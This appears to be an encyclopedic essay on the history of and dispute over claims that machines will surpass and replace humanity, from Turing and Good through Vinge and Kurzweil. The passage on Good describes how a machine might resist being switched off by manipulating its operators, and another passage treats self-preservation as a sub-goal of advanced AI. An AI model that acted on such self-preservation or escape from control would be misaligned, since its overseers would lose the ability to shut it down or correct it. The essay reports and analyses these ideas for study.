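# Whether machines will surpass and replace humanity: the dispute among AI researchers and the social history of singularity claims

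## What is claimed, and who counts as an expert

Since the 1950s, some scientists and writers have predicted that machines will exceed human intelligence, improve themselves without limit and replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed about this, and some regard it as the most serious question their field faces while others regard it as a distraction. Many of the best-known statements have come from people outside the field, including novelists, physicists, entrepreneurs and politicians. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and within days Elon Musk posted much the same. *AI singularity explained*, by the journalist Shivam, compared these remarks with others from the heads of AI companies and concluded that the speakers were using the same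 terms for several different positions.

People who worry about AI also disagree with one another. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that press coverage hides many separate disagreements by dividing people into two camps, one alarmed by present harms and the other by future catastrophe. People differ over whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can measure intelligence, and how much control anyone has over how a technology develops. Someone's answer to one of these questions is a poor predictor of their answers to the others.

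### Five claims in one sentence

"Machines will surpass and replace us" contains at least five claims:

- Human-level AI is possible.
- It is near, meaning a matter of years or a few decades.
- Once it exists, it would quickly become far superhuman.
- It would escape human control.
- It would replace humanity, either by accident or because people chose to let it.

Each claim usually depends on the ones above it, but not always. A machine with only human-level ability might escape control if a million copies of it were running. People in full control of their machines might deliberately hand the world over to them, and a few researchers would welcome that.

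An invented example shows why the split matters. Ines and Paul both build language models. They agree about whether human-level AI is possible and how soon it will come, but disagree about the claims that follow. Each figure below is the probability one of them gives a claim, assuming the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is possible | 99% | 99% |
| It arrives within 20 years | 80% | 80% |
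| It quickly becomes far superhuman | 10% | 70% |
| It escapes human control | 20% | 70% |
| It replaces humanity | 25% | 70% |
| All five (the product) | 0.4% | 27% |

If seven of ten researchers share Ines's figures and the other three share Paul's, it is true both that "experts agree that human-level AI is coming" and that "experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity". The average of their estimates of the chance of replacement is about 8%, though none of the ten believes that number.

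A person can think a risk deserves attention and also think it gets too much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine-learning training or publications how far they agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the group agreed with both, because the shares add up to 120%. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the survey is a weak guide to the whole profession, but this doesn't affect the overlap among respondents.

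A single number leaves out these distinctions. The most quoted one is "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates of 0% for Yann LeCun and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern machine learning, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write on AI risk. The paper takes these figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and treats them as guesses. Even if they are exact, LeCun's 0% does not show which of the five claims he rejects.

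### The machines in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, but definitions vary widely. Field defined it for survey respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a far harder test than matching a competent office worker. 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had in effect already arrived. Unless Huang and Field's doubtful respondents use the same definition, it is impossible to tell whether they disagree about what machines can do or only about what AGI means.

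Surveys of researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to cost less than people. A machine that could write any legal brief, but at ten times a lawyer's fee, might count as AGI but would not count as HLMI.

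The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which excludes even the best chess program. Writers in this tradition also use "intelligence" in a technical sense. Muehlhauser (2012), following Yudkowsky, defines it as an agent's capacity to steer the world towards what it prefers, across many domains and with few resources. This definition does not refer to human minds or consciousness, but it assumes that agents have preferences, which is contested. The University of Toronto's Ajay Agrawal, whom Shivam quotes, holds that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. Agrawal could therefore accept any level of machine ability and still doubt the claim about escape from control, at least where it involves a machine resisting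 its makers for reasons of its own.

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. This process would take a machine from one level to the next, and the rapid rise in ability that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and AI will probably take it over first. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building new factories. These delays matter for the word "quickly" in the five claims, since a loop that depends on new factories cannot run as fast as one that only needs new code.

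Shivam treats recursive self-improvement as a yes-or-no threshold that observers can check. In practice, how much a system "helps to build" its successor varies. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reported in 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, while staff still chose the research problems. In 2025, Altman called the stage AI had reached a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. It seems more useful to ask which parts of the process still need people than whether the process exists.

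### Three meanings of "singularity"

In the broadest sense, a technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer control or predict technological change. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three ideas that go by this name, each with a modest core claim and a stronger version.

Accelerating change is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty. The strong version holds that progress follows a curve smooth enough to predict when specific advances will come. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the term "singularity", expects human-level machines around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence around 2045.

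The event horizon is novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge's idea that our forecasts fail once minds smarter than ours shape events. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. Taken strictly, the idea implies that the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the feedback loop set out above, known as the intelligence explosion. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and ability rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

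The modest versions of these claims fit together well enough, but Yudkowsky, who lists himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion, points out that the strong versions contradict each other. Anyone who extends today's curves to describe 2099 is predicting what lies beyond the horizon and assuming that smarter-than-human designers would not change those curves.

People still mix them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026 that "the singularity is here". His lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), quoted Vinge on a point where old models must be discarded. But its main forecast was that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. That is a claim about acceleration, and a strict believer in the horizon could not make it. In July, the cognitive scientist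 Marcus had complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives defined the term. He tried several definitions and found that none were met: people can still switch the systems off, for instance, and have not merged with them. Marcus could accept most of Clark's evidence, such as AI's part in solving old mathematical problems, without giving up these objections.

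### Whose knowledge counts

Claims about machines that nobody has built raise the question of who has the authority to judge them. The sociologists of science Collins and Evans (2002) offered a way to think about this in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They were concerned that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so governments must decide whom to listen to before anyone knows who is right.

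Collins and Evans started from their own fieldwork among scientists, where a visiting sociologist begins with no expertise. After long immersion, the visitor may gain interactional expertise, enough to talk competently with specialists about their work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it. Neither depends on a certificate. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident dropped radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, sheep farmers there knew things about grazing and rainwater that government scientists did not. Collins and Evans count those farmers as contributory experts who lacked the interactional expertise to make the scientists listen.

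The scheme also limits authority on a contested question to what Collins and Evans call the core-set, the people who have done the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theories, often a dozen or so. Other scientists, however eminent, have no more authority on it than any other citizen. This is relevant to the famous non-specialists whom the scholar Vassilis Galanos calls "expanding experts". Collins and Evans add that people further from the research tend to be more certain, because they hear a tidied version of the argument. Outsiders can still judge whether a speaker has been reliable before or whether a claim is suspiciously self-serving, an ability Collins and Evans call discrimination.

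Critics answered that nobody can say who the real experts were until a dispute is over, and Sheila Jasanoff, a leading scholar of science and policy, commented on the paper in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (Jasanoff 2003). Collins and Evans later described the theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. For AI, the theory's most important gap is that it offers almost no help in deciding which fields are relevant, which has to be settled before asking who is expert within a field. Collins and Evans acknowledge this in the 2002 paper.

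Under this scheme, no single profession is the final authority on all five claims. Machine-learning researchers are best qualified to judge what present methods can do, which is part of the question of whether human-level AI is possible. Philosophers and brain scientists also have relevant expertise on that question. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, argues that the brain is a mechanical system that other materials could in principle emulate. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a different skill from building systems, and a forecaster with a good record may have expertise that an engineer lacks. Whether progress would then run away depends on how much each round of research yields, which economists study, and on how fast factories can be built, which chip engineers know about.

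Escape from control is mainly the concern of AI safety researchers, and here the gap in Collins and Evans's theory matters. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is a basic idea in safety research, that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better. But the same correlation would appear if sceptics had glanced at the literature, judged it weak and declined to learn its vocabulary. Field's safety researchers knew slightly less about the mainstream machine-learning topics on his list, though there were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme where he worked. Readers who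 think safety research is a sound discipline will take these figures as evidence of ignorance among the sceptics, while those who think it closer to astrology, which Collins and Evans exclude however skilled its practitioners, will not be troubled by them.

Experts can settle less about whether machines should replace us than about whether they will surpass us. Philosophers can clarify what would be lost if machines succeeded us, and economists can work out trade-offs. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, examines how large a chance of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. But the choice of whether to run that risk, or to hand over to machines deliberately, belongs to what Collins and Evans call the political phase of a decision, in which people have a say because they have a stake.

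The categories blur in Clark's case. He was a journalist before he joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. He calls himself a narrator of AI, an agent in it and a "translator" between communities. Collins and Evans argue that translation requires at least interactional expertise in both communities, which Clark plausibly has. Listeners have to use their own discrimination to weigh his stake in Anthropic.

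### What "speculative" can mean

The most common objection to the later claims is that they are speculative. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, other researchers objected that the letter focused too much on speculative risks and ignored harms that were already happening. "Speculative" can mean at least four things, and each calls for a different reply.

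A claim may be untested for now. Collins and Evans call work "Golem science" when researchers could come to agree on it but have not yet done so. One such question is whether an AI system can design a better successor without human help, which a test could answer.

Other claims are untestable, at least before the event. The strict event horizon is the clearest case, since any outcome is compatible with the claim that nothing about the future can be predicted. The undated claim that human-level AI is possible could be proved by one working machine but not refuted by any number of failures. Collins and Evans also describe historical sciences, which study unique trends instead of repeatable experiments, and reflexive ones, where the outcome depends on how people respond. They put global warming in both groups. Loss of control over AI also belongs in both, because people who heed a warning may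 prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

"Speculative" can also be a polite way of saying unlikely. Calling something unlikely is an estimate, and it needs as much support as the estimate being rejected. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people worried about extinction assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. The same complaint applies to anyone who confidently puts the probability at zero.

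Finally, a claim may simply be about the future, like a pension forecast. This is not a defect in itself, and the objectors of 2023 were mostly arguing about priorities instead. They held that harms already happening to identifiable people should come before harms that may never happen. A person could accept all five claims and still agree with the objectors.

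## The first predictions and the first objections, 1950–1979

Novelists imagined machines displacing people long before anyone had built a computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler urged newspaper readers to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race, and he returned to the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. After the Second World War, people who worked on computers began to predict that machines would displace humans.

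### Turing's remark and Good's argument

The mathematician Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s underlies the modern computer, raised the possibility of machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme. Most of the talk describes how a schoolmaster who knew nothing of a machine's inner workings would teach it English and games such as chess, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. In the final paragraph, Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he wrote, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing had argued with some care that learning machines were possible, but he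 gave loss of control only a few sentences and did not explain why more capable machines would end up in charge.

Others were thinking along similar lines. In lectures in 1949, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, the mathematician John von Neumann said that above a certain level of complexity automata could build more complex automata, and that the process could become "explosive". I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied this idea to intelligence. He wrote in 1959 that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its lasting form:

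1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

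A book extract on Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof". The first three steps follow almost by definition, but that does not prove that anyone can build the machine. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it in the twentieth century. He also thought designers would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, and much of his paper is a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meaning.

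Step 4 is the weakest. If each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, ability doubles about every seven generations and keeps growing. But if improvements get harder to find and the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation would ever be more than 22% better than the first machine. Good's premises are compatible with either pattern, and he gave no evidence for choosing between them. A machine that outclasses any one person might also fail to outclass the thousands of people who jointly improve computers. Writers from 2010 onwards produced more formal versions of the argument to deal with such gaps.

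People often leave out the condition about docility when they quote Good, though Vernor Vinge kept it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good took it seriously. In 1970 he explained why switching off the power might not work: the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation". His argument shows how a machine could keep itself running, but it assumes that the machine would want to.

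### Predictions with dates

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who helped to found AI research, made the most specific forecasts. In a 1957 talk, which he and his colleague Allen Newell published the next year, he predicted four things that would happen within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973.

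| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion by 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem by 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music by 1967 | Missed; critics argued about later attempts |
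| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs by 1967 | Some did, most did not |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain between about 1972 and 1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved "within a generation" | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |

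In the eleven years between his forecasts, Good postponed his central date by fifteen years, from 1979 to 1994. Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late.

Simon's 1960 forecast is less extreme than it looks in lists such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, which dates it to 1965 and quotes it without its context. In the original, he went on to say that people would keep the jobs where their relative advantage was greatest, such as work on rough ground and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon's qualification therefore limits his claim about replacement but not his forecast about machines' abilities, which proved wrong.

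Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer.

### The prediction in *Life*

The period's most notorious forecast is attributed to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, who may never have made it. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with an average person's general intelligence would exist "in from three to eight years", that it would reach genius level within months, and that its powers would be "incalculable" soon afterwards. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this too hopeful and estimated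 15 years.

Minsky denied making the statement Darrach attributed to him and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser collected evidence that supports Minsky. Bert Raphael, one of the builders of the robot Shakey, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never happened and that many quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, although according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor.

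Minsky may still have said something like what *Life* printed. He later recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had published an ambitious forecast of his own, that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. *Life*'s version shortened the deadline to a few years and added runaway progress afterwards.

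The same article has an early statement in favour of machine succession. Darrach quoted the researcher Ross Quillian on which side he would take in a conflict between people and machines: "My loyalties go to intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise." Raphael's complaint is a reason to be cautious about this quotation too.

### Four objections

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, wrote the most substantial early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. He argued that game-playing, translation and problem-solving programs had all succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stagnated. Researchers assumed the early progress would continue, and Dreyfus compared them to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

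Chess programs counted out possible moves one after another, but Dreyfus argued that a strong player first sees that one part of the board matters and only then starts counting. Similarly, people usually understand an ambiguous sentence from the situation, without listing its possible meanings. Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit because people have it without being able to state it. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that AI rested on unexamined assumptions, among them that the mind works by applying rules to separate pieces of data and that people can state in formal terms everything they know. He thought that human understanding also depends on having a body and needs.

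AI researchers largely ignored Dreyfus or misreported him. When he lost a game to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967, some treated the defeat as a refutation, although his report had described what existing programs could do. Muehlhauser found the 1965 report "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", but noted that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written rules of the time. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh compared his predictions with those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. They concluded that the Dartmouth scientists should have been the more reliable forecasters by any reasonable measure, but that Dreyfus's predictions proved more reliable.

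Later systems avoided much of Dreyfus's objection by abandoning the method he attacked. Modern neural networks learn from examples and can recognise a face or follow an ambiguous sentence without anyone writing down the rules. His claim that understanding needs a body is still disputed. His point about first steps still holds, because success on one task does not show how far away the goal is. But a long run of successes on very different tasks makes his tree-climbing comparison less apt.

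James Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his report in 1973 alongside replies. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but thought the attempt to build general-purpose robots had achieved little. He thought the main obstacle was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with each step. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means searching about 590 trillion sequences, which would take a computer checking a million a second almost nineteen years. A program that solved a toy problem might therefore fail on a real one, however fast computers became. McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about this problem from the start.

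Researchers found ways to manage the combinatorial explosion in board games. Deep Blue combined fast hardware with methods for discarding bad lines of play, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned which moves were worth considering. The combinatorial explosion still exists, but these systems succeeded because they had a good guide to the search. Nobody knows whether every problem allows such a guide. Designing a better machine is also a search through possibilities, so Lighthill's objection is relevant to the fourth step of Good's argument, although he did not direct it at that step.

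The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). He wrote that the field had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". One of his targets was "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hoped it would have. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may persuade himself and his readers that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. His best example was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name had caused needless excitement.

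This objection still applies to more capable systems. Companies now describe their models as "reasoning", but the word alone is no evidence that the models reason. However, McDermott's argument only weakens claims that rest on the label, so if a program proves a theorem, the proof still counts whatever the program is called.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked what machines should be allowed to do. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him develop it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw ELIZA as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not act as judges or therapists even if they could do the work, because these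 roles require respect and understanding between people. He also opposed uses with irreversible effects that nobody could fully foresee. McCarthy, in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book", complained that Weizenbaum's moral judgements were vehement but vague. Weizenbaum's question matters more as machines become better at the work he wanted to keep for people.

None of these critics paid much attention to Good's intelligence explosion. Dreyfus and Lighthill doubted that existing methods would lead to human-level machines, so they had little reason to ask what such machines would do next.

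### What lost funding taught researchers

Governments cut AI funding several times in these years. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that it saw no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government stopped funding translation projects. After Lighthill's report, Britain stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities, and around the same time the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its AI spending.

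Researchers became more guarded about their forecasts. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying it would take conceptual breakthroughs and "five to 500 years". One collection of published forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. In 1984, at the height of the next boom, McDermott chaired a panel at which senior researchers warned younger colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter". AI researchers coined the term themselves.

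Some of this evidence is thin. Muehlhauser notes that people with close ties to one network of futurists gathered the forecasts, and that most early AI papers gave no dates. He knows of no survey between the 1972 one and one in 2005, so nobody seems to have measured how much opinion changed in those years.

It is even harder to show that the loss of funding caused the caution. Crevier says that older researchers realised during the 1970s that their schedules had been far too optimistic, but they could have learned this from failed programs without losing a grant. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson recalled that overall funding held up in the 1970s, and called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, remembered the opposite effect, saying in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

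## The singularity becomes a public idea, 1983–2011

While AI researchers grew more careful about dates, the idea of runaway machine intelligence spread through science fiction, popular science and the technology industry. Few of the people spreading it did AI research, and in 2008 the field's professional association set up a panel to respond to them.

### Vinge's two texts

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. Under *Singularity*, the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists his short column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as the earliest printed use. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history beyond that point would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.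 Part of his evidence came from writing novels. He thought nobody could set a realistic story more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

In 1993 Vernor Vinge gave a fuller version of his argument at a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* described four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer might reach it, a large network might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and his main evidence was that hardware had been improving steadily. He thought merging people with machines would probably be easier than AI alone, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. Another writer had pointed out to him that for thirty years AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years, so Vinge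 gave dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The essay also describes how he might be wrong, though people who cite it seldom mention this. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, computers would still become impressive, but nothing would wake up. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because designers could no longer manage the complexity. In 2007 he gave a talk on what would follow if the singularity did not happen.

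Vinge was much more confident that no one could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else achieves it first. This is a claim about politics, and neither mathematics nor hardware trends can establish it.

### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a forecast with graphs, mainly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He studied computer science and literature at MIT. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, introducing him in the transcript *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017), mentioned his music synthesizers, his reading machines and a National Medal of Technology. Kurzweil was not an academic researcher, but he had built systems that recognise print and speech, which gave him what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise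 in one part of AI.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that technology progresses exponentially because, as in biological evolution, each stage supplies the tools for the next. He also argued that people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

His model of computing has three quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N is total spending on computing. He assumes that:

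1. V is proportional to W, because better knowledge produces better machines.
2. W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, because people use computers to design computers.
3. N grows exponentially.

If spending stayed constant, V would grow by the same percentage every year. With spending growing at a rate g, and computing power growing at a rate k to begin with, the solution is

V(t) = V₀ × exp[(k/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

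This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also rises exponentially. If computing power starts out growing at 25% a year and spending doubles every twenty years, computing power will be growing at 50% a year after twenty years and 100% after forty. Kurzweil's algebra gives a slightly different formula, in which the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year. The slip does not affect his forecasts, because the curve he fitted to his data is a true double exponential.

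The data were the speeds of 49 calculators and computers, per $1,000 in constant dollars, from the machines used in the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. On a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. His fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

which gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
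|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | About 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | About 10^26 | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. On this estimate, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2023, and of ten billion brains in about 2049. He pointed out that the dates hardly depend on the estimate. If it is a thousand times too low, the first date moves only to about 2032. The dates depend much more on the shape of the curve for computing power per dollar. If, after 2000, the doubling time had returned to two years, the first date would be about 2046.

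Kurzweil said that enough hardware would not by itself produce intelligence. He thought the most compelling plan for the software was to copy the brain's design, with robots the size of blood cells scanning the brain from inside by about 2030. He also expected computers to learn by reading the world's books and journals.

### Arguments about the curve

A common objection to exponential forecasts is that growth stops when something runs out. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they have eaten the food, so their numbers follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so overall growth continues. He thought physical limits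 would not matter in this century.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, argued that overall growth must also follow an S-curve. Kurzweil's 2005 book had used lists of milestones in the history of life and technology that Modis had collected. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis wrote that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, and that more careful fitting would have shown Kurzweil that US economic growth was already departing from an exponential. He also wrote that if the exponential were right, 2025 would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century, which it does not appear to have done.

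The early part of an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. When a quantity is at 1% of its eventual ceiling, the two curves differ by only about 1%, so even good data on the past cannot show which one is right. The underlying disagreement between Modis and Kurzweil was about how far away the ceiling is.

The choice of data matters more for Kurzweil's wider claim about technology in general. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Progress has no unit of measurement, as computing speed does, so someone has to decide whether the wheel and the World Wide Web count as one milestone each. People also remember recent events in more detail, so a list of milestones will tend to cluster near the present even if progress is not accelerating.

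The economist Barkley Rosser raised another problem in a comment at Econlib (2005). The number of patents had been growing faster for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth, as one would expect if research has diminishing returns. Kurzweil's model leaves out this possibility. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that knowledge grows in proportion to the square root of V instead of V itself, rising spending produces only ordinary exponential growth instead of double exponential growth.

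Other critics objected to the word itself. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often by going to infinity, but an exponential is finite at every date and has no special point. That is why the writer Kevin Kelly called his critique "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that he meant a comparison with a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, not infinity. He thus retreated from a mathematical claim to one about how the future looks to us.

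In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted an issue to the singularity. Contributors included Vinge and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann of the Technical University of Darmstadt. Nordmann accused believers of sloppy reasoning and of extrapolating too far. He objected more strongly that imagined futures take moral attention away from present problems that need it. He thought it more useful to ask why so many people were ready to believe in the singularity than whether it would happen.

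The best-known attack on Kurzweil's timetable came from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and founder of an institute for brain science, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) allows that a singularity might happen one day but places it very far off. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, breaks the argument into steps in its summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding it by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, but Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of a "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about the brain, the more variation they find and the harder it becomes to understand. This contradicts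 the second assumption in Kurzweil's model, that knowledge makes further knowledge come faster.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such criticisms. He also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the design it encodes cannot be very long, and because the brain repeats the same patterns many times. But short instructions can be hard to decipher, and the genome produces a working mind only through a growing body and years of learning.

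Later events did not fully support either side. Much of the progress after 2011 came by Allen and Greaves's third route, through neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of data. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from a few years later, Selman noted that the core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. That supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware, and modern language models do learn by reading. But brain scanning, which he considered the most promising plan, contributed little to them.

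### A warning and two organisations

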